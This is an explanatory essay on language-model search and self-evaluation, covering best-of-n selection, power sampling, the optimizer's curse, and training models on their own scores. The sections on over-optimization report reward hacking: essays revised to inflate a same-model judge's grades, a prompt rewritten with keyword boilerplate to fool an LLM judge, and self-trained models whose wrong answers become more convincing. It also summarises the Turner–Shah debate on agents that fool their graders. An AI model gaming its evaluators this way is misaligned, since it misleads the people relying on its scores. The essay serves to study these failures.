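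But repeated conditioning turns into maximizing. If the program keeps a plan only when ten verdicts in a row are good, the weights become $p(y)V(y)^{10}$, and the third plan gets 97% of the probability. Ten verdicts would justify such a large update if they were independent evidence about the plan, but they are samples from one evaluator looking at the same text, so they share its mistakes.

Conditioning and maximization can also be combined. To fix the empty outputs, Yoshida and colleagues first conditioned on a length and then searched for the most likely text of that length. In a translation model and a story model, the results were almost always fluent when the length was sufficient.

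### Where the published systems fall

In Sharon's comparison of published systems, the searches by Yao and colleagues have no likelihood term. They rank states by self-score alone, so their ranking rule counts as maximizing. The model's probabilities affect the search only through the proposer, which generates the states to be ranked.

The beam search by Xie and colleagues combines the two readings. With equal weights on likelihood and judgement, its score $E$ ranks chains by the product of the two, which is also the weight for conditioning on a good verdict at every step. Without randomness, the search therefore looks for the most likely chain given that every step passes. With randomness, it draws the chains to keep from candidates the model has already sampled, with weights of $\exp(E/\tau)$. With many candidates, each round approximates a tilted distribution with $b = 1/\tau$. Likelihood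 then counts twice, once when the model samples the candidates and once in $E$. Because the search lowers $\tau$ after each step, it gradually moves from something like conditioning toward maximizing.

Levin tree search doesn't use the model's evaluations and favors short, likely chains of reasoning. It is harder to say what Monte Carlo searches maximize, because they can explore by one rule and choose the answer by another.

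Every search that chooses step by step faces the problem of tokens A and B again, with steps in place of tokens. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method that samples several blocks of text, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from there. The paper acknowledges that choosing blocks this way does not optimally solve the problem for the whole text. The highest-scoring first thought leads to the best finished text only if the scores predict the final result well. Selecting among complete answers avoids this problem, and the same paper reports that returning the best of several complete samples comes close to sampling from the tilted distribution.

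### Measuring selection pressure

The KL divergence gives a number for selection pressure. A commonly used formula puts the divergence for the best of $n$ independent samples at $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best of } n \,\|\, p) \le \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The limit is 0.81 nats for $n = 5$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$, so pressure grows slowly with the number of samples. The texts the program returns are typically about twice as probable as they would be without selection at 0.81 nats, and about 37 times as probable at 3.6 nats.

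The actual divergence can be much lower than the formula gives. If a model can write only two answers, each with probability one half, and the score prefers one of them, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, no matter how many samples the program takes. The formula is nearly exact when each text is so improbable that samples rarely repeat, as with long passages of prose.

Selection pressure adds up over steps. If a program samples five thoughts at each of three steps and keeps one each time, the total is at most 3 × 0.81 ≈ 2.4 nats. Five complete chains take about as much text as those 15 thoughts, but choosing one of the five chains allows at most 0.81 nats. In Yao and colleagues' writing task, where the program chose one plan from five and then one passage from five, the limit is 1.6 nats. The formula does not directly apply to their Game of 24 search, because the model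 listed its options in one reply and the program compared states from different branches.

Choosing in short steps can move the output far from the base model. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds on this KL divergence for a method that chooses a reply in blocks of 16 tokens, using separate reward scores. Choosing between two candidates per block allows up to 2.9 nats over the whole reply, and choosing among 16 allows up to 27.7. Choosing once among 16 complete replies would allow up to 1.8.

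Choosing the best of $n$ samples can make any given text at most $n$ times as probable, because the text has only $n$ chances to appear. If the model writes something once in a million tries, choosing the best of 100 samples will return it in at most one run in 10,000.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed to impose a limit of this kind. It ranks outputs from a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction $f$ of the probability mass, and samples from it in proportion to the original probabilities. With $f = 0.5$, the second and third plans make up the top half, so the three plans have probabilities 0, 0.6 and 0.4. No text becomes more than $1/f$ times as probable as before, even if the score is badly wrong.

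Choosing the best of $n$ samples can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the limit rises as the designer draws more samples. A quantilizer with $f = 0.1$ picks at random from the top ten of 100 samples, or the top 100 of 1,000, so its limit stays at a factor of ten. This limit does not protect against faults that are already common in the base distribution. If a program applies the quantilizer at three successive steps, the combined limit is a factor of 1,000.

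### What can a search gain without outside information?

A search that uses only the model cannot add information that the weights lack. Huang and colleagues argue that it can still improve answers, because a model may contain knowledge that rarely appears in ordinary samples. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model toward texts with a high "self-reward", a score that comes from the model alone. Their main example is the likelihood of the whole text. This is easy to compute for a given text, but finding the most likely text can be intractable. A model's prompted judgement of a text is also a self-reward.

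Sharpening works only under two assumptions. The first is that the model already writes the desired text often enough for a program to find it, which Huang and colleagues call coverage. If the text has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the program needs about 1,000 samples. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample texts and check their likelihoods needs a number of samples proportional to the average of 1 divided by this probability. The second assumption is that better texts get higher scores, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

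To test this, they sampled up to 50 answers per question and returned the most likely one. This beat ordinary sampling for every model and task, but did not always beat greedy decoding. Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples. More samples sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model was weak at the task or because the most likely answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. With 50 samples, nearly every question had at least one correct answer, so the method was limited by the score used to choose an answer rather than by coverage.

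Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, pursue the same idea with the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

Power sampling draws from the tilted distribution with $V(y) = \log p(y)$ and $b = \alpha - 1$. It differs from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the first token is either A or B. The continuations after A have probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, and those after B have 0.9 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with B only 16% of the time, because B is the less probable token. With $\alpha = 4$, power sampling starts with B 77% of the time, because B leads to the most likely complete text.

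Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program replaces the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, r(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, r(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$
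4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

Here $r(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. Including it corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. The program sometimes accepts a less probable text, so it doesn't just move toward the most probable one it can reach.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, the method had these success rates on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA):

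| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, without further training or external checks. However, low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points it gained on MATH500, with a fraction of the computation. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Accuracy was highest at $\alpha = 4$, and Karan and Du note that choosing the most likely text is not necessarily best for reasoning.

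Work in 2026 has made the method much more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) generates several texts in parallel. It is 7 to 40 times faster than the original sampler and matches or beats it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain about the next token, since the power distribution changes little elsewhere.

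A faster sampler still depends on the assumption about scores. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a different paper from Karan and Du's, puts it plainly: among continuations of the same prompt, the more probable ones tend to be more often correct. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give an identity that shows how much depends on this. For any property $f$ of a text, such as being 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

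$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(f(y), \log p(y)\big)$$

The same holds for any tilted distribution, with $b$ in place of $\alpha$ and $V$ in place of $\log p$. Giving a score more weight raises accuracy only while higher-scoring texts are more often right among the texts the system would currently produce. Once that stops being true, adding more weight leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

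Zenn and Geiping then measured how probability relates to correctness on six sets of tasks. Across different questions, a model's more probable answers were usually more often correct. But a search relies on comparing answers to the same question, and among repeated answers to one question the correlation was as often negative as positive, with a positive average only on MATH500. So power sampling reliably found more probable texts but did not reliably find more correct ones, and no method consistently beat sampling at a low temperature. Weighting votes by probability also mostly did worse than counting them equally.

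Results were similar on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Power sampling solved 10.0% of 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than greedy decoding. It solved 13.8% on 30 problems from 2025, about the same as greedy decoding. The share of answers that ended in repetition, a familiar fault of very probable text, rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

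Prompted judgements, like likelihood, can help a search only if they rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance. When they don't, as with CodeLlama-13B on one set of database questions, using them to guide more search doesn't improve the results.

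## What happens when search or training pushes hard on the model's own judgement?

A score can rank branches correctly most of the time and still be wrong about the top one. A program that picks the highest-scoring branch favors good branches, but it also favors branches that the evaluator overrates. As it compares more branches, the largest overestimate among them grows. At some point the score may keep rising while quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization.

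### Why the top score is too high

Suppose that every branch has the same true worth, 0.5, and that each self-score misses it by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. (To keep the arithmetic simple, let scores go above 1.) Any single score is right on average, but the highest of several is not. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ scores averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(V_1, \dots, V_n)\big] = 0.5 + 0.2\,m_n$$

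where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five draws and 2.51 for 100. The best of 5 branches therefore looks like 0.73 and the best of 100 looks like 1.00, although all of them are worth 0.5. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

An inflated score does little harm by itself. If the branches' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 100 branches has a score of 1.06 but a true value of about 0.61. Only a fifth of its apparent lead over the average branch is real, but choosing it is still better than choosing a branch at random.

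Rare, large errors cause the damage. In the earlier example, branches are worth 0.5. If one branch in 50 has a flaw that makes the evaluator score it 1.2 when it is worth only 0.2, a set of five branches contains at least one flawed branch about 10% of the time, and a set of 100 does 87% of the time. When a flawed branch is present, the search almost always chooses one. As the search grows from five branches to 100, the average worth of the chosen branch falls from 0.47 to about 0.25, while its average score rises.

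Averaging repeated ratings of each branch reduces the part of the error that varies between ratings. With 20 independent ratings, random error falls from 0.2 to about 0.045, and the best of 100 equally good branches then looks like 0.61. This fits the gain that Koh and colleagues' web agent got from averaging 20 judgements. But averaging doesn't reduce any error that is the same every time the evaluator sees a given branch. If this fixed part has a standard deviation of 0.12 and the varying part 0.16 (which together make 0.2), the best of 100 still looks like 0.80 however many ratings are averaged. Mistakes that the proposer and evaluator share because they have the same weights are likely to be fixed in this way.

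### More candidates, same quality

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the Zhou who led the work on LATS) measured the effect on a model that judged its own work. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judged every program without running it. Hidden unit tests showed which programs worked. With one candidate per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points above the true pass rate. When the judge selected the program it rated highest out of 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

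The extra selection didn't improve the programs there, but it didn't make them worse. A search that discards unfinished solutions can do more harm. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested a beam search guided by separately trained evaluators, or verifiers. One kind predicted whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, and the other predicted whether each step was correct. The paper compared this search with writing the same number of complete solutions independently.

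When each method produced one solution, search guided by the step checker scored over 20 points higher on GSM8K than independent sampling. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, a harder set, independent sampling overtook search guided by the outcome predictor at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. For one of the two models, search went from 7 points ahead to 24 behind on the hardest MATH problems, where people would most want to use it, and from 12 ahead to 3 behind on the easiest.

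These figures measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any of the solutions is right, so they favor independent samples, which are more varied. Coverage does still show how much good work the search threw away. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome predictor, a promising partial solution was available at some step, but the search pruned it. At the first step, as the number of candidates grew to 256, more problems had a good candidate among them, but the verifiers' success at selecting one levelled off or fell.

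Yu and colleagues trained their verifiers on labelled solutions. There is no obvious reason to expect untrained self-scores to hold up for longer.

### When the writer sees the grade

In these experiments the proposer didn't know how the evaluator had scored its work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when it does. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is meant to measure, and the paper examines whether this can happen within one conversation, without any training.

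They started from 23 college application essays that people had written. One model, under two prompts, was both author and judge.

1. The judge graded the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall grade, and suggested improvements.
2. The author rewrote the essay in light of the grades and comments.
3. The two repeated this for five rounds.

Three human annotators with a background in the humanities graded each essay by the same rubric, without seeing earlier drafts. A second copy of the judge also graded each essay on its own and had no influence on the rewriting.

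GPT-3.5 and the human annotators gave the original essays similar grades. GPT-3.5's grades then rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. Both sets of grades kept improving only on grammar. With GPT-4 as the judge, the grades were also inflated, but by less, and the human grades were rising by the end.

The second judge's grades stayed close to the human ones, even though it was the same model. This complicates the explanation Pan and colleagues favor, that the author and judge exploit the same misreadings of the rubric because they share weights. Shared weights may be necessary for a gap between the judge's grades and the human ones, but they were not enough to produce it. The gap also depended on how many earlier rounds the author and judge saw. It appeared when both saw the same number, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw a single round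 and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant.

Most of the tree searches described so far give the evaluator a fresh prompt for each state, so they resemble the second judge more than the first. LATS is closer to the risky arrangement because it adds the model's accounts of past failures to the prompts for both roles, but it also has external checks to correct the model.

Optimizing an accurate score can also cause harmful side effects that the score doesn't measure. Another group, whose first author is also called Pan, had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, a score that left out toxicity. As Pan and colleagues describe that work, the tweets became more toxic along the way, judging by the reactions of simulated users.

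A judge's grades can also reveal which features it rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote an agent's prompt to get better grades from a language model. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the program changed the prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them, which raised the grades without adding anything to the explanations. The judge had a similar weakness. Its designers had tuned it until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small subset of cases, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

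### Evaluations, or what they are about?

In 2022, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner used this problem to argue against a class of agents in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only goal is a high evaluation. If the designers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. A plan that fools the grader into a high estimate meets the actor's goal as well as a plan that makes diamonds, and a capable actor will deliberately look for plans that fool the grader. In Turner's view, the agent is aligned to evaluations of diamonds rather than to diamonds, and improving the grader doesn't change that.

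Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard. At first they behave alike. As they get cleverer, the second child learns what sways his mother's judgement and has an incentive to use that knowledge, while the first keeps working hard. Turner does not object to merely using evaluations. Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is not optimizing a grader, because the plan's purpose isn't to produce that feeling.

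Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that an agent searching all possible plans for the top rating would exploit the rating, but doubted that Turner's alternative escapes the problem. He argued that any useful AI system selects its plans strongly for something, and that either design can go wrong when people try to convey to the system what is good. A trainer who means to teach an agent to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, and it would then pursue pictures just as strongly. Shah also pointed out that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the agent it grades can't find its errors, and that considering only two or three plans is not safe in itself, because safety depends on where those plans came from.

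Turner answers in a follow-up essay, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, which treats values as influences on decisions and says that they "steer optimization; they are not optimized against". A person who values candy has many small habits of thought that lead towards candy, and would still value it if a few of those habits were deleted. The person has no internal candy score to push as high as possible. An agent that values diamonds and can think about its own thinking would also predict that looking for plans that fool it leads to fewer diamonds, so it would avoid looking, though it might still fool itself by accident.

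Shah was not convinced that this separates the two designs, because an agent that wanted high evaluations could also reflect, and might protect its grader from changes that would defeat its purpose. An agent that valued diamonds and wanted to make them efficiently would keep checking how much impurity a diamond can contain, so it would also be searching for borderline cases of its own concept. Another participant replied that both designs face the problem of instilling the right goal, but only the grader-optimizer also has an incentive to make its evaluator err. Shah thought the sizes of the errors mattered more than the number of problems.

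Shah is right that instilling good values could be as hard as building a good grader, and Turner's essays don't show otherwise. But Turner does identify a real difference in incentives. Finding a plan that the evaluation wrongly rates highly is a success for an agent that aims for high ratings, but a failure for an agent that uses the ratings to pursue what it values.

How does this apply to a program that takes the top self-score? The model, as proposer, usually doesn't fit the description of Turner's actor. In the Game of 24, the search program asks it for next steps and never tells it the scores, so nothing in the setup directs it to look for steps that fool the evaluator. The selection rule does fit, though in a weak form. It ranks states by the evaluations alone, and contains nothing about the puzzle that could lead it to distrust a surprisingly high score. Nor does it have anything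 like the reflection that Turner relies on. A fairly accurate description of the whole system is therefore a grader-optimizing rule applied to proposals that were not designed to exploit the grader. (Whether such a system has goals is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

The supply of proposals limits the damage, because choosing the best of $n$ samples can make a text at most $n$ times as likely (see the previous section). Shah's remark about small numbers of plans applies directly, since the search is only as safe as the distribution it draws from. Self-refinement weakens this protection by feeding the model's evaluations back into generation, and training on self-scores weakens it further.

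### Training makes the selection permanent

When a developer trains a model on its own scores, each round starts from a model that already favours the kinds of answers it scored highly, so the effects of selection can multiply. If each round trained the model to reproduce perfectly the answers it picks as the best of four, five rounds could make an answer up to $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as probable as it was at the start. A single selection would need at least 1,024 samples to allow the same increase.

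Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a simple example. The model writes several replies to a prompt, grades them under another prompt, and trains to prefer its highest-graded replies to its lowest. It became better at following instructions and at grading. The researchers had first trained the model on human-written replies and human rankings.

Self-taught lookahead, a method that Mendes and Ritter published in 2025, trains the evaluator in a tree search. From a given state, the program scores the states that could come next and trains the model to give the starting state the best of those scores. The program receives no reward, although in a task like web shopping it does receive the real next page from the website. They reported that a fairly small open model trained this way could guide a search about as well as GPT-4o.

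However, the training target is a maximum, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. With five possible next states all worth 0.5 and the noise from the earlier example, the model would learn to value the first state at 0.73. If the same noise recurred one step further back, the model would learn a value of 0.97 there. Real rewards at the end of the task would lower these values, but the method doesn't use them.

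### Rewarding confidence

Other methods reward the model for being confident or for agreeing with itself, without asking it for a judgement. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy in the model's next-token predictions and reports better reasoning without using correct answers in training. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a related measure called self-certainty. When training maximized self-certainty directly, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when self-certainty only set the weight of each answer relative to the model's other answers.

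In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues compared five such rewards on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with about 17,000 math problems. One of them rewards an answer for matching the majority of the model's own samples. For a while, training with this reward worked as well as training with the true answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The same thing eventually happened in nearly all of the many settings they tried. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

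A short calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If training fully optimizes the reward while a penalty of strength $\beta$ holds the model near its previous version, one update gives

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This is the tilted distribution again, with the majority vote as the score. Suppose the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 2, and a wrong answer starts with a probability of 40% and the right one with 35%. After three updates, the wrong answer has 84% and the right one 9%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. He et al. prove that, as long as the majority answer stays the same, the process converges on it, whether or not it is correct.

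The early gains can still be real, because making the model more consistent raises accuracy on problems where its most common answer is right but it often misses it. Training the model on 25 problems, one at a time, changed its top answer between right and wrong for only three of them. For the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. The effect on other problems was less predictable. Training on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still led the model to the right answer on two problems it hadn't trained on.

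Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, for the same reason that the most probable translation is often empty. Two rewards based on average uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. The rewards based on majority voting and self-certainty also degraded, but more slowly.

Wrong labels seem to drive the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) also trained a model on its own majority votes. Performance improved and then declined rapidly, and the votes became less accurate before the decline began. Masking the wrong votes kept training stable, but identifying them required the true answers.

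*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable. Its theory predicts that models that start out confident enough are stable, not just slow to collapse. This matched the experiments, where the answer did not change on any problem across 18 configurations with 16 random seeds each, even in runs ten times longer than usual. Accuracy stayed at its initial 80%. This kind of stability does not improve the model, because wrong answers are preserved along with correct ones.

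### Training mistakes to be convincing

Zhou trained a model on its own prompted judgements, which are closer to the scores used in tree search. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The setup prevented long reasoning so that the model would make many mistakes. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still got about 20% right. When the reward was based on the true answers instead, the same training raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and did not inflate the acceptance rate.

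The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple form. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,f - a\,m \;\le\; 1 - a$$

The gap can reach 80 points for a model that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it was right at least 76% of the time and the gap was between about 9 and 13 points. This limit keeps the gap small for strong models on easy tasks, but people mostly use search on problems that the model often gets wrong.

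Requiring three models from different developers to agree helped little, as the panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made things worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three at once. The result also depends partly on chance. When a Gemma model took over both roles, three of five training runs showed the inflation.

One change to the judging did work, which was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, down from 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer, even though it could see the proposed answer the whole time. A separate run used a stricter version as the reward, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the proposed answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

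This remedy is useful only in a narrow range of cases. The judge could solve 93% of these problems, while the proposer, with its reasoning suppressed, got 20% right. A search program with such a judge could skip the search and return the judge's answer. When the stricter judging supplied the reward, it prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. On the coding problems, answering first reduced overrating by a larger model but slightly increased it in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, so it can't be used for tasks such as voting on plans for a short story.

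### A model that trains on its own best work

Multi-agent self-supervision (MASS) is an ambitious attempt to have a single model do everything. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen3.6-27B on open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. Each cycle works as follows.

1. The model writes a workflow, a text that divides a task among several copies of itself and specifies what each copy reports back.
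2. The copies carry out the task, running code as they go.
3. The same model compares the result with the best one so far and explains its verdict.
4. The model revises the workflow in light of that feedback. Steps 2 to 4 repeat about ten times.
5. The copies carry out the task 18 times with the best workflow. The model compares the results in pairs and ranks them, and the 15 best runs become training data.

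The retrained model fills every role in the next cycle. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as outside judges only to report how well the method did, and the model never received their verdicts.

After two cycles, the model beat its original version in 69.9% of judgements on three tasks that were not in the training data. Its own verdicts matched those of the outside judges 93% of the time, up from 73%, although the training data contained only work on tasks and no examples of judging. On public benchmarks, the results depended on what was doing the grading:

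| Benchmark | Before | After two cycles | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (research papers, 0–10) | 1.58 | 2.40 | Two language models |
| AstaBench (research reports, 0–1) | 0.053 | 0.067 | A language model with a checklist |
| ScienceAgentBench | 28.8% | 31.7% | Running the programs |
| DSBench (data modeling, 0–1) | 0.473 | 0.482 | Hidden correct values |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.5% | 35.2% | Hidden tests |
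| SWE-bench Verified | 62.6% | 61.1% | Software tests |

The two large relative gains were in scores given by language models. Among the scores that didn't depend on a language model's judgement, two rose slightly and two fell slightly, by amounts not much larger than the variation between runs. This doesn't prove that the model learned to please judges, because the last two benchmarks test programming rather than research and may be further from the training tasks.

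The larger gains came from finishing more often. On MLR-Bench, where a missing paper scores zero, the model delivered 31 of 60 papers before training and 50 after, while the average score of a delivered paper fell from 3.07 to 2.88. On AstaBench, deliveries rose from 60 to 91 out of 120, and the average score of a delivered report fell from 0.105 to 0.088. Lee and colleagues caution that these averages cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the work got worse. Finishing more often is still valuable, and the trained model also scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per token on the four research benchmarks.

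MASS did not show the collapse that He and colleagues saw, but it also pushed much less hard on the model's judgement. Keeping 15 of 18 runs can make a run at most 1.2 times as common in the training data as among the samples. The workflow search selects more strongly, but it ran for only two cycles, so its results can't show what would happen after more.

Some of the apparent learning may be a change in habits. The original model handed work to copies of itself in 1 of 110 runs, and the retrained model did so in 87. When the researchers told both the original model and the model from the first cycle to organize a team, the first-cycle model won only 53.5% of the judgements. The original model could mostly work this way already, and training made it do so without being asked.

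In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), an agent writes its own grading criteria and applies them to its own work. The same criteria can choose branches in a tree search. The researchers train the agent to write criteria only by comparing the resulting grades with verified outcomes, which ties its self-evaluation to something outside the model. With those criteria, the search solved more tasks. When the researchers tried a reward that needed no verified outcomes, performance got worse.

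## Does adding search make the system a goal-directed agent?

Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 solver can reject a first step because the remaining numbers cannot make 24. Choosing a step by where it leads is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Whether this makes the solver an agent depends on how we define an agent, and on whether we are asking about the model's weights, the search program or the two together.

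Unlike the solver, a web agent such as Koh and colleagues' takes steps that change something other than text, even if only the database behind a test copy of a shopping site. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) classes their agent as a best-first search. A later system, *WebOperator* (2025), takes more care to back out of bad branches safely. With GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, it completed 54.6% of the tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of copied websites, while two earlier tree searches completed 35.8% and 37.2%.

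### Searching for a high score

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Tree search fits this definition almost perfectly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search.

Each system as a whole meets this definition. The solver searches through partial solutions and the web agent searches through sequences of actions, and each ranks what it finds by a number that the program stores. The search program alone doesn't meet the definition, because it can't rank anything until the evaluator supplies the numbers. Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly that training might produce a network that runs this kind of search internally, but adding a search program around a network is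 not evidence that the network does this.

However, a route planner that runs A* also meets the definition, and few people would worry about its goals. The definition specifies a mechanism but sets no conditions on what the objective is about or how long the system pursues it.

### Adapting to different consequences

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that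 happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

A thermostat isn't an agent either, because it would keep switching on its heater even if someone had converted the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently for a machine that cools the room. For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues similarly treat the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights no longer change.

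By that reasoning, GPT-4's weights aren't an agent. But Kenton and colleagues also point out that it is easy to tell a person about a change in ordinary language, and we can tell a language model the same way without changing its weights. If the puzzle's rules changed so that answers had to make 25, the solver would keep making 24 until somebody edited its prompts, and would then rank states by whether they could reach 25. The solver resembles the thermostat when its prompts are fixed, but counts as an agent when considered together with the person who writes them.

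The web agent can discover during a task that an action's effect has changed. If a shop's "lowest price first" button began to put the most expensive items on top, the agent would click it, the evaluator would presumably give the resulting page a low score, and the program would go back and try something else. The whole system passes the test within a single task, even though its weights, like the solver's, are frozen.

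The ability to adapt here comes more from feedback than from search. An agent that takes one action at a time and never backtracks also sees the wrongly sorted page, and it may click something else next. Search lets the program learn about the change on a branch it can abandon. So adding search to a system that already observes the results of its actions probably helps it adapt better, but doesn't make it an agent if it wasn't one already.

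### The easiest way to predict it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people can predict a system from its physical makeup or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this into a calculation. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, because a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain its curved path. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heats when it's too cold" and "tries to keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

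Their method compares two families of descriptions. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best action for it. If both families start with equal odds, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions give to the observed behavior, and $M_d$ is the same for the device descriptions.

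A much simplified version for the Game of 24 compares one device description with one agent description. Suppose a solver chooses ten first steps, and nine of them leave 24 within reach. Under the device description, the solver chooses steps the way GPT-4's unaided chains do, which leaves 24 within reach about 40% of the time. Under the agent description, it tries to reach 24 and gets a step wrong 10% of the time. The ten choices have a probability of $0.4^9 \times 0.6 \approx 0.00016$ under the device description and $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$ under the agent description. If the two descriptions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the solver is an agent is above 99%.

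The answer depends on which descriptions we compare. Someone who has read the code has a better device description, "keeps the states with the highest scores", which also predicts mistakes such as the crossword search's rejection of "agend". Describing the system as trying to solve the crossword doesn't predict this rejection, unless one also attributes to it the false belief that "agend" is a misspelling. Describing it as seeking high ratings from GPT-4 predicts the rejection directly, which recalls the dispute about grader optimization in the previous section.

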